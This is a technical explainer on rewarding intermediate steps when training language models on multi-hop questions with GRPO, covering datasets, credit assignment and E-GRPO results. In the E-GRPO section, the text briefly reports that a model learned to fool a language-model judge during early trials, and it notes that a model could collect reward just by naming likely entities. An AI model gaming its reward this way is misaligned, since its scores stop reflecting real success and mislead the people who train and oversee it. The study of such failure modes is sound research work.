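# Rewarding each step of a reasoning chain: does it make language models follow long chains more reliably?

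## What are chained reasoning tasks, and how are language models trained on them?

A chained reasoning task is a question that takes several lookups to answer. The solver uses each fact to find the next, until the last one gives the answer. Researchers have long used such questions to test whether language models combine information from several places. Developers now also train models on them, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

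To answer the question "Who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*?", a solver can first identify the actor as Leonardo DiCaprio, then the film as *Titanic*, and then the director as James Cameron. Each step is a *hop*, in which the solver applies a relation (such as "director of") to one entity to find the next. The hops form a *dependency chain* because each hop after the first needs the entity found in the previous one. DiCaprio and *Titanic* are *bridge entities*, which the question doesn't name but the next hop needs. The *gold chain* is the reference path to the answer, here *The Revenant*, DiCaprio, *Titanic*, Cameron. A grader usually needs it to mark the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

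The term "bridge entity" goes back to *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where Thom Yorke is the bridge. Longer questions can branch. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats a question as a graph whose arrows show which earlier answers each hop needs. One of its questions asks for the number of Germans in a former colony, identified only as being on the same continent as Aruba and once ruled by the country where Prazeres is found. The solver must find both South America and Portugal, in either order, before it can identify the colony as Brazil.

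Trivedi and colleagues call reasoning connected when every hop depends on the output of the hops before it. They test for this by deleting the earlier answer from a later sub-question and checking whether a strong model still gets it right. The *Revenant* question would probably fail this test. If DiCaprio's name were removed from the last part, a model could still answer James Cameron by guessing the most famous film of 1997.

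### Where the gold chains come from

Three families of task supply most of the evidence on step rewards, and they differ in how much of the chain they record.

The most widely used family of tasks is multi-hop question answering over text, in which the model either reads a fixed set of paragraphs or finds them itself with a search tool. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs and collected 112,779 questions that were meant to require both. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, but the dataset has no other gold evidence and doesn't record the answer to the first hop. One can often recover that answer because the bridge entity is normally the title of one paragraph and appears in the text of the other, as *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) explains. But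 when Yang and colleagues classified 100 of their questions by hand, only 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the next hop.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from the bottom up. They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to one was a named entity that the other mentioned. After discarding pairs that failed their connectedness test, they ended with about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops, with the answers Belfast, Northern Ireland and pound sterling. Every question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and one supporting paragraph per hop, which is mixed into a context of 20 paragraphs, according to *ConRAG* (2026). The sub-questions, answers and supporting paragraphs together form a complete gold chain. Long chains are scarce,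 though, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counted only 1,144 usable four-hop questions in the training set, compared with 14,019 two-hop questions.

A third text dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, stores its chains in the most structured form, with each of its 192,606 questions accompanied by evidence triples (entity, relation, entity). *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced the dataset, which combines Wikipedia text with structured data. Some questions don't name the bridge entity. For example, a question about someone's paternal grandfather requires the solver to find the father first, without mentioning him.

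If a dataset lacks the reference a trainer wants, another model, called the teacher, can write one, but the quality of this gold chain then depends on the teacher. *GlobalRAG* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a teacher model to produce 8,394 worked solutions, with plans and sub-answers, for questions from these three datasets.

Questions can be built from paths through a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples. Each path is already a dependency chain, so the chain exists before anyone writes the question. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) take random walks through Wikidata5M, a large knowledge graph, and give each path to a language model, which writes a question whose answer is the last entity. They discard paths that loop. They also keep only relations that lead to one target or nearly one, because a hop with many right answers would make the question ambiguous.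 "Film starring DiCaprio" would fail that filter, but the *Revenant* question narrows the choice by giving the year. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) also avoids ambiguity in its two-hop questions from Wikidata, for instance by using only novels with a single author.

Every path in the graph gives a chain, but a solver may not need that chain to answer the question. Qian and colleagues therefore reward the question-writing model only when the full set of passages makes the answer more likely than any shortcut they test, such as a single passage or no passage. They did this because of an audit of Dr. Zero, an earlier system that wrote its questions from text passages. Dr. Zero's question-writing model had produced more than 80% of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and most of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

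The remaining tasks are synthetic relational puzzles. The best known come from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), which uses a program to generate a random family tree, pick a relationship to ask about, and work backward through the rules of kinship to select facts that prove it. Templates and 6,016 crowd-written paraphrases turn the facts into a short story. The program draws names at random, so a model cannot answer from memory. In one example, reproduced in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022), Dorothy and her brother Michael go for ice cream, and Michael is the proud father of Donald. The stored proof is that Donald's father is Michael and Michael's sister is Dorothy, so Dorothy is Donald's aunt.

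*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) does the same for spatial relations. It places objects on a grid and describes them pair by pair ("A is above B"). The task is to work out where one object is relative to another when no sentence compares them directly. The chains have one to ten hops. In the clean version, a question with k hops comes with exactly k facts, while the noisy version adds distracting facts (*Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024).

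These puzzles stretch the definition of a hop a little. The story usually names everybody, so the solver has to work out an intermediate relationship or position instead of a hidden name, and a reward for that step has to check it. In exchange, the chain is almost exact and can be as long as the experimenter likes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found nine short CLUTRR stories in which the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relationships. The same paper places frontier reasoning models among the strongest systems on CLUTRR. Smaller models and hybrid methods still have trouble with its long stories.

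### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning begins with a model that can already write. Researchers call this model the *policy* and one complete attempt at a question a *rollout*. A rollout for the *Revenant* question may be a few lines of reasoning and a name. If the model has a search tool, the rollout also contains its queries and the passages they returned.

A program then gives the rollout a reward, usually an *outcome reward*, which is a single score for the final answer. Luo and colleagues, for example, give 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference after standard text clean-up and 0 if it does not, though they also add other rewards. "James Cameron" gets 1 and "Steven Spielberg" gets 0, regardless of the reasoning steps before the answer.

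The reward has to change the model's weights somehow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For any token it wrote, calculus gives the direction in which to move the weights so that this token becomes more probable. The *policy-gradient update* multiplies that direction by a number for how well things went:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

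Here π is the probability that the model gave the token, ∇ marks the direction that raises that probability, and A is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that updates from a handful of rollouts are noisy, especially when the rewards are all zeros and ones, and that subtracting a suitable baseline reduces the noise without changing the update's average direction. With raw rewards, a failed rollout scores 0 and has no effect on the model, but subtracting a baseline makes the model less likely to repeat it.

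An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the baseline at every token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

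*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five rollouts, three right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. If only one had been right, its advantage would have been +2.0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. Some researchers want to drop the division because it gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, but Lambert's textbook points out that rare successes on hard questions may be exactly what we want the model to learn from.

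The formula produces one number per rollout, and GRPO applies it to every token the model wrote in that rollout. Suppose one of the two failed rollouts correctly identified DiCaprio and *Titanic* but then named the wrong director. The tokens that identified DiCaprio would still get −1.22, like the rest, and rewarding each step is meant to fix this problem.

Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage is a cruder approximation for longer rollouts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, calls this uniform advantage crude but says it works for shorter rollouts. A grade-school arithmetic problem takes around 500 tokens, hard competition mathematics takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and an agent that uses tools over dozens of turns can take several hundred thousand.

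### What "more robust" can mean

Papers on step rewards often report that their models have become more robust, and the word covers at least three results.

Following chains more reliably can mean higher accuracy on familiar kinds of questions. For example, a model trained on two- and three-hop questions about films and awards may then answer more unseen questions of the same kind correctly. Most headline scores measure this kind of improvement.

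Reliability can mean accuracy on longer chains. For example, the question "Where was the director of the 1997 film starring the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant* born?" adds a fourth hop to a chain of three. To measure this kind of reliability, researchers train a model on short chains and test it on longer ones. CLUTRR includes a standard version of this test, in which training stories have two or three relations and test stories have up to ten.

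It can also mean accuracy when the wording is harder but the chain is the same length. "Who was behind the camera on the 1997 picture whose male lead later took an Academy Award for playing a trapper mauled by a bear?" has the same bridge entities and answer as the original. Adding distracting facts also makes the text harder without changing the gold chain. CLUTRR tests both, using paraphrases that Sinha and colleagues held out of training and stories with superfluous facts about the family.

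Longer chains are harder even if nothing else changes. Trivedi and colleagues show that a model that gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, completes k hops with probability at most pᵏ. At 90% per hop, that is 73% for three hops and 35% for ten. If training raises per-hop accuracy to 95%, the figures become 86% and 60%. The gain on ten-hop chains is about twice the gain on three-hop chains, even though the model has only become more reliable at single hops. A large improvement on long chains is therefore poor evidence of a new skill in chaining unless the experimenter also reports accuracy hop by hop.

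People also do worse on longer chains. On CLUTRR, crowd workers under time pressure scored above 70% on stories with up to three facts and 40 to 50% on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time got every story right, so the long stories are solvable, and the crowd workers' lower scores came from how they worked through them.

Many papers test on a dataset that the model did not train on and call the result generalization. Luo and colleagues train on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, then also test on two other datasets, Bamboogle and WikiHop. Such a test is useful, but a new dataset changes the topics, the phrasing and the mix of chain lengths together. Luo and colleagues report that many WikiHop questions need evidence from only one hop, so a better score on those questions is weak evidence of better reasoning over chains of any length.

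## Why does one reward at the end not show which step failed?

Suppose a model attempts the *Revenant* question three times. In the first rollout it finds DiCaprio, *Titanic* and James Cameron. In the second it finds DiCaprio but picks *Romeo + Juliet*, a 1996 film, and answers Baz Luhrmann. In the third it starts with the wrong actor, Matt Damon, and goes on to *Good Will Hunting* and Gus Van Sant. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.47, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

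| Rollout | First hop | Second hop | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | DiCaprio | *Titanic* | James Cameron | 1 | +1.41 |
| Near-miss | DiCaprio | *Romeo + Juliet* | Baz Luhrmann | 0 | −0.71 |
| Complete failure | Matt Damon | *Good Will Hunting* | Gus Van Sant | 0 | −0.71 |

In the near-miss, the tokens that name DiCaprio get −0.71, the same as the tokens that name Matt Damon in the third rollout, even though DiCaprio was correct. The figures vary a little with the implementation. The system in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) divides by the sample standard deviation, which would give 1.15 for the successful rollout and −0.58 for each failure. Without the division, the values would be 0.67 and −0.33. The two failures get the same value in every version, unless the reward includes partial credit for finding DiCaprio.

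The group is more informative than any one rollout in it. DiCaprio gets +1.41 from the success and −0.71 from the near-miss, a net of about +0.7, while Matt Damon gets about −0.7. If the first steps were worded alike, the combined update would favour the right actor. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes GRPO as providing credit between rollouts but none within a rollout. The model can learn about the first hop only from the contrast between successful and failed rollouts, so at least one rollout has to succeed.

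### How quickly successes run out

If a model gets each hop right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail on a k-hop question is (1 − 0.6ᵏ)⁸.

| Hops | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Rollouts needed for at least an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.52 | 9 |
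| 10 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 115 |

When all eight rollouts for a question fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the question gives no update. This happens 95% of the time on ten-hop questions, even though about five of the eight failed rollouts get the first hop right.

Groups of rollouts fail completely more often when questions vary in difficulty, even if the average success rate stays the same. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 rollouts per group, a question with a 20% success rate gives an all-failed group only 2.8% of the time. If half the questions instead have a success rate of 5% and the other half 35%, the average is still 20%, but about 22% of groups fail completely, nearly all of them on the harder half. In a dataset that mixes short and long chains, the questions that give no update will usually be the ones with long chains.

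Training runs lose many questions this way. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems, even with sixteen tries at each. The paper calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone" and addresses them by giving the model the opening of a reference solution. In a run described in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. That figure also includes any groups in which every rollout was right, where the model has less to learn.

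### Do hops fail independently?

The arithmetic above assumes that every hop is equally hard and that one failure doesn't affect the next. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, measured how accuracy falls with depth on family-relation puzzles modelled on CLUTRR. Chen trained a transformer with only about a million parameters to judge whether a stated relationship was correct, using ordinary labels rather than reinforcement learning. Guessing scores 50% on this task. The training chains had two to five hops. Accuracy was 81.7% at five hops, at least 66% at six and seven, and close to chance by nine. Chen attributes the decline to the same compounding, assuming that later steps don't selectively repair earlier errors.

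A constant p explains only part of this decline. If the model guesses whenever its chain breaks, 81.7% accuracy means it completes about 63% of five-hop chains, which requires getting about 91% of hops right. At nine hops, the same rate would give 72% accuracy, well above what Chen found. Something other than accumulated errors probably also lowers accuracy on chains longer than those in training.

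Steps aren't independent for large language models either. *Omanic* (2026) splits multi-hop questions into single-hop parts and asks a model both the parts and the full question. When the model gets every part right, it still answers only about 60% of the full questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. The benchmark's fourth hop is also harder than the earlier ones when asked alone, so p isn't constant either.

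Other departures from the formula make success more likely, as when the model corrects its own error or guesses the answer from the last part of the question. The formula is therefore a fair guide to how fast successes can become rare, but it does not replace measuring them.

### What averaging can recover

The outcome reward is still valid. Its purpose is to raise the model's average final score, and the policy-gradient update built from it is an unbiased estimate of how to do that, meaning it is right on average over many rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this standard result. GRPO departs from this result because it divides by the standard deviation, which reweights questions, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

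With rewards of 0 and 1 and no division, the formula that Mishra and colleagues derive reduces to a simple contrast. If a fraction s of the rollouts succeed, then

update = s(1 − s) × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

Here the direction of a rollout is the change in weights that would make the whole rollout more likely. Anything equally common in successes and failures, such as a stock opening phrase, cancels out. A correct first hop doesn't cancel because it is more common in successes. In the example with p = 0.6, it appears in every success but in only 38% of failures on two-hop questions, 57% on five-hop questions and 60% on ten-hop questions. So with enough rollouts, the update favours the correct hop even on long chains.

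The factor s(1 − s) falls from 0.23 at two hops to 0.006 at ten, so the useful part of the update becomes very small. A trainer then needs many more rollouts to distinguish it from the noise.

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, works out how many for a chain in which one wrong step rules out success. Let P be the probability that a rollout gets all the remaining hops right after a correct first hop. The true advantage of that hop is (1 − p) × P, but a single rollout shows only a 1 or a 0. By Li's formula, the noise comes down to the size of the signal only after averaging

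n = (1 − P) / ((1 − p)² × P)

rollouts that took the correct hop. With p = 0.6, that is about 4 rollouts for a two-hop chain, 42 for five hops and 614 for ten. On the ten-hop chain, 99% of rollouts fail even after a correct first hop, so their final scores look almost the same as those of rollouts that started wrongly. These figures are also optimistic, because Li assumes that the trainer knows the baseline exactly. Later hops are cheaper to credit because less can go wrong after them. Resampling from an intermediate state doesn't remove the cost for early hops, since each new rollout still has to survive the rest of the chain.

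Wei and colleagues prove a milder result. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to the number of actions in a rollout. Their bound on the noise relative to the signal is also proportional to that number, but only if the true gradient doesn't shrink as rollouts get longer. The gradient does shrink in Li's chain, so the growth there is exponential.

An upper bound doesn't show that the noise actually grows, so Wei and colleagues also carried out more than 1,200 training runs. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose second network can give different tokens different advantages. On a simulated pendulum with a single reward at the end, GRPO consistently outperformed the PPO version that relied most on that network once the batch reached 4 rollouts for attempts of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions, and 65,536 for 200 actions.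 When they trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, GRPO began to outperform PPO at about 1,000 rollouts. Large batches can thus make up for a crude signal, but the batch size needed rises steeply with length, at least on the pendulum.

How much a single reward at the end weakens the signal for each action varies by task. Zhang estimates that the signal is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but says elsewhere in the same survey that no universal multiplier exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of rollouts and how the actions' contributions correlate.

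### Causal credit and its proxies

Even a trainer that could run as many rollouts as needed would have to decide what credit for a step means. Zhang defines causal credit as the difference between the average final scores of two branches that start from the state just before the step. The model takes its original step in one branch and a stated alternative in the other. Everything after that step must follow the same procedure in both branches.

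By this definition, the credit for naming DiCaprio depends on the alternative and on what the model does next. Compared with naming Matt Damon, naming DiCaprio earns a lot of credit if the model can usually get from him to *Titanic*. But it earns no causal credit, even though the hop is correct, if the model never finds the film from either actor or would guess James Cameron after both.

Zhang shows that if a trainer restores the same state and runs both branches, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of causal credit. Records of past rollouts may not be enough to estimate it. For example, a model might choose between two databases, one of which may be out of date that day, and by coincidence always choose one that works, so every recorded attempt succeeds. The first database might always work and the second half the time, or the other way round. Both possibilities would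 produce the same record, so nobody could tell from it which choice was better. The problem is smaller when a model only writes text, because the text so far is nearly the whole state, and larger when it searches the web or uses other tools.

Most step scores don't come from such reruns. Zhang classes scores from trained critics, language-model judges and process reward models (which score intermediate reasoning steps) as proxies unless someone has checked them against actual continuations. Matching an entity against the gold chain is also a proxy by this standard, because it shows only that the hop was correct, and a correct hop usually, but not always, helps the model reach the answer.

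### Right answers through wrong steps

Outcome rewards can also reinforce a wrong step when the final answer is right. Suppose a rollout names the wrong actor, Matt Damon, then guesses the most famous film of 1997 and gives the right answer, James Cameron. It gets a reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces the wrong actor along with the right answer. Researchers call such answers *spuriously correct*.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires each reasoning step to correspond to one knowledge-graph triple supported by a single passage, and sorts violations into ten types in four categories. The examples below apply these categories to the *Revenant* question.

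| Category | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Overthinking, inefficiency, off-topic, redundancy | Looking up who directed *The Revenant* |
| Attribution | Unsupported, premature attribution, information miss, contradictory | Going straight from *The Revenant* to *Titanic* without identifying the actor |
| Logical | Logical fallacy | Concluding that Cameron directed *Titanic* because he wrote it |
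| Final answer | Wrong conclusion | Finding Cameron but answering Steven Spielberg |

On some benchmark questions, a model can do little but guess or rely on memory. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to extract triples from the supporting passages of three datasets, then looked for an unbroken path to the reference answer. They found no such path for about 3% of HotpotQA questions, 4 to 7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11 to 14% of MuSiQue, the dataset with the most carefully assembled chains. Of 150 flagged questions they checked by hand, 2% were false alarms. In 77% of the correctly flagged questions, the passages lacked evidence needed for the answer. A model trained with an outcome reward is still rewarded for answering these questions correctly.

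Kwon and colleagues also classified the errors that models made while reasoning. Of these errors, 64.1% were procedural and 59.0% fell in the first three steps. The share in the first three steps is weak evidence that early steps are harder, because every rollout has a first step and far fewer have a tenth. Neither percentage measures how often a faulty chain ends in a right answer.

In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels reasoning step by step, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the given text still reached the correct answer. In some of them, the model used a remembered fact that happened to agree with the reference. In others, it made an error and corrected it later, so not all of these correct answers were lucky guesses.

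*StepGap* (2026) reports a higher figure. Its automatic checker flagged missing evidence in 12 of 13 correct answers to multi-hop questions and in 56 of 69 wrong answers, a slightly lower proportion. Because the checker flags most answers of either kind, the result is weak evidence of how many of the 13 correct answers were spurious.

Many faulty steps also have no effect on the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that when a successful rollout contains an error, the answer rarely depends on it.

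Even so, rewarding unsupported answers can change what a model learns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, studied models trained with Search-R1, a common method that gives a search-using model one reward for its final answer. They counted a correct answer as supported if it appeared in a passage the model had retrieved. Training a three-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on all seven benchmarks, but the supported share of its correct answers fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The average share over the seven benchmarks rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, so the decline was not general.

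Both errors appeared in the same training run. GRPO penalised useful searches. Of the tokens the model wrote in searches up to the first one that returned the answer, 38 to 51% were in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. GRPO also rewarded steps that didn't help, as 33 to 40% of the tokens with positive advantages were in redundant searches or in rollouts that never found the evidence.

Liu and colleagues show that the two errors can cancel the credit for searching. Within a group, the total advantage of the rollouts that found the evidence is proportional to how much more accurate they were than the rest. Suppose four of eight rollouts find the evidence, and three of those answer correctly, while one of the other four does. The rollouts with evidence then have a total advantage of +2. If three of the other four also answer correctly from memory, the total is zero, and finding the evidence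 earns no net credit.

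## How can each intermediate entity earn its own reward?

A simple way to reward an intermediate step is to store the name of the entity it should find, then check whether the model writes that name. Programs that generate multi-hop questions already have these names but usually discard them once the question is finished. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the names and use them to score failed rollouts, a method they call Entity-aware GRPO (E-GRPO). The *Revenant* question is their running example.

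### How E-GRPO scores a rollout

One training question starts as "Who was the director of *Titanic*?" A language model makes it harder by replacing *Titanic* with "the 1997 film starring Leonardo", then Leonardo with a description of his Oscar. Each name it replaces becomes a gold entity. For other training questions, Zhao and colleagues sample a cluster of linked entities from a knowledge graph, have a model write a deliberately vague question about them, and keep every entity in the cluster as a gold entity.

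During training, a program looks for the full name of each gold entity in the model's thoughts, the reasoning it writes between searches. It skips the search results because a name often turns up in a result that the model never uses. When Zhao and colleagues also counted names in the search results, many failed rollouts got high scores. They use exact matching instead of a language-model judge, partly because it is faster and partly because the model learned to fool the judge in early trials.

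The score compares each rollout with the best one in its group:

match rate = gold entities named in this rollout / most gold entities named in any rollout of the group

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, or α × match rate if it is wrong

Rollouts that are malformed or too long get 0. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the default is 0.3.

The total number of gold entities cancels out of the match rate. If a question has five gold entities and the best of eight rollouts contains only one, that rollout still has a match rate of 1. As Zhao and colleagues point out, an irrelevant gold entity therefore does little harm, since every rollout will probably omit it. But a relevant entity that every rollout omits has no effect on the reward either.

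E-GRPO gives every correct answer a reward of 1, even if the rollout mentions none of the gold entities, so spuriously correct answers still earn the full reward. By contrast, *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) rewards a rollout for covering the entities on a knowledge-graph path only when its answer is right.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether naming gold entities goes with answering correctly by having a seven-billion-parameter search model try each question eight times. Its correct attempts named more gold entities than its wrong ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, because it compares attempts at the same question. But it doesn't establish that naming the entities led to the correct answers.

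An exact match is weaker evidence than a resolved hop, because a model can name an entity before confirming that it fits. In one published example, the question describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, proposed an international research programme and won a British medal. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the gold entities are Tegetthoff (the ship), International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. These are three facts about one man, so a solver can identify him first and check them afterwards. In the successful rollout, the model already treats Weyprecht as the likely answer when it writes that it needs to confirm whether he received the Founder's Medal. The program would count the medal as found at that point, so a model could collect reward just by naming likely entities.

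A model trained with plain GRPO got the same question wrong, answering Julius von Payer, the expedition's other leader. The thoughts in that rollout contain two of the three gold names. E-GRPO would give it a reward of 0.2 if another rollout in the group named all three.

### What partial credit does to a near-miss

With α at 0.3, the three rollouts for the *Revenant* question now get rewards of 1, 0.15 and 0. The near-miss earns 0.15 because it names one of the two gold entities that the successful rollout names. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation 0.44.

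| Rollout | Gold entities named | E-GRPO reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | DiCaprio, *Titanic* | 1 | +1.41 | +1.40 |
| Near-miss | DiCaprio | 0.15 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| Complete failure | None | 0 | −0.71 | −0.87 |

E-GRPO gives partial credit by combining the entity scores into one number for the whole rollout. The near-miss gets a smaller penalty than the complete failure, but the tokens that name DiCaprio still get −0.53. The tokens that choose *Romeo + Juliet* get the same −0.53, which is a lighter penalty than before, although that step is still wrong. Local credit would apply a separate signal to the tokens of each step.

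Across the group, the net advantage of DiCaprio, the correct first hop, rises from +0.71 to +0.87, while Matt Damon's falls from −0.71 to −0.87.

The effect is larger when every rollout fails. Suppose the group contains the near-miss and two complete failures. Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from this group. Under E-GRPO, the near-miss is the best rollout in the group, so its match rate rises to 1. The rewards are then 0.3, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. This makes the model more likely to name DiCaprio, and Zhao and colleagues list this extra signal as one of the method's two main benefits. But the model also gets +1.41 for choosing *Romeo + Juliet* and for answering Baz Luhrmann.

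A smaller α would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to α. With α at 0.01, the three advantages would not change. E-GRPO reinforces wrong steps along with right ones most often on long chains, because they produce the most groups without a success.

A wrong answer can get a positive advantage even when another rollout in its group succeeds. In a group of eight, suppose one rollout succeeds, a second finds DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director, and the other six find nothing. The second rollout earns 0.3, the group's mean reward is 0.16, and every token in the second rollout gets an advantage of about +0.41, including those that name the wrong director.

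### Does it beat plain GRPO?

Zhao and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on 11,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning with about 1,000 questions, once with GRPO and once with E-GRPO. They trained the smaller model in two environments: simulated search over a stored copy of Wikipedia, and the live web. They trained the larger model only on the live web.

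The table gives the accuracy of the smaller model trained on the stored Wikipedia, with GRPO first and E-GRPO second. The last column gives the same models' accuracy on the live web.

| Benchmark | Type | Stored Wikipedia (%) | Live web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 75.1 → 79.6 | 77.2 → 80.4 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 65.1 → 69.0 | 73.8 → 73.7 |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 74.4 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 85.6 |
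| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 31.2 → 32.8 | 34.9 → 34.9 |
| Natural Questions | Single-hop | 51.5 → 55.8 | 55.9 → 59.1 |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 82.0 → 83.9 | 89.3 → 90.4 |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 50.4 → 50.2 | 50.1 → 50.2 |
| Average | | 61.4 → 64.2 | 66.2 → 67.8 |

E-GRPO does better on average in both environments, but much of the gain has little to do with following chains. Scores on Natural Questions, which needs only one hop, rose about as much as scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the live web, the average gain was 1.6 points on the multi-hop benchmarks and 1.5 on the single-hop ones. Scores on MuSiQue, which has the strongest safeguards against shortcuts, rose by 1.6 points in one environment and not at all in the other. The model may have become better at searching in general.

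The other four benchmarks, including the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH, are harder and require extended web research. For these benchmarks, both models trained on the live web. In the columns for three attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt (%) | 7B, three attempts (%) | 30B, one attempt (%) | 30B, three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 → 36.9 | 44.7 → 51.5 | 47.6 → 48.5 | 62.1 → 65.1 |
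| BrowseComp | 6.3 → 9.3 | 11.7 → 16.1 | 12.3 → 12.9 | 18.9 → 21.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 → 18.1 | 31.5 → 32.1 | 25.7 → 26.4 | 38.8 → 41.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 → 42.0 | 56.0 → 59.0 | 45.3 → 46.7 | 65.0 → 66.0 |

Every score rose, but the average gain on one attempt was 2.2 points for the smaller model and only 0.9 for the larger. The GAIA test has 103 questions, so the larger model's gain there is about one question. Gains over three attempts were bigger. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to more varied solutions, since E-GRPO also encourages promising but unfinished ones.

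The larger model also made fewer tool calls during training with E-GRPO than with GRPO, with both methods averaging roughly 11 to 13 per rollout. When Zhao and colleagues extended training from 80 steps to 120, E-GRPO remained more accurate and still used fewer calls.

The smaller model's scores on all four web benchmarks rose as the weight α went from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3, then fell at 0.5. On BrowseComp they were 6.3, 7.2, 9.3 and 6.3. At 0.5, scores on BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch were lower than with plain GRPO, perhaps because training had begun to favour finding entities over answering. Reducing α to zero during training of the larger model made no consistent difference.

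The matching rule matters less. Exact matching misses alternative names, so Zhao and colleagues also had a language model list five to ten variants of each entity. Matches against this longer list correlated more strongly with correct answers, but retraining the larger model with the list raised scores by at most 0.7 points.

E-GRPO did less well in an outside comparison. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, retrained E-GRPO and GRPO as baselines for a rival method. They used models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested each at two limits on rollout length. E-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in all eight comparisons on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, but lower in all four on BrowseComp and three of four on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp-ZH, the larger model scored 17.1 with E-GRPO and 24.1 with GRPO at the shorter limit.

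Zhang and colleagues suspect that rewarding wrong rollouts misdirects training, so their method rewards intermediate steps only when the final answer is correct. When they rewarded these steps in all rollouts, the smaller model did worse on all four benchmarks, dropping from 54.0 to 40.3 on xbench-DeepSearch. They attribute this to wrong rollouts getting positive advantages when few others in the group succeed, as in the group of eight above. This could plausibly explain E-GRPO's losses too, but their experiment doesn't test that directly because it used their own step reward rather than E-GRPO's.

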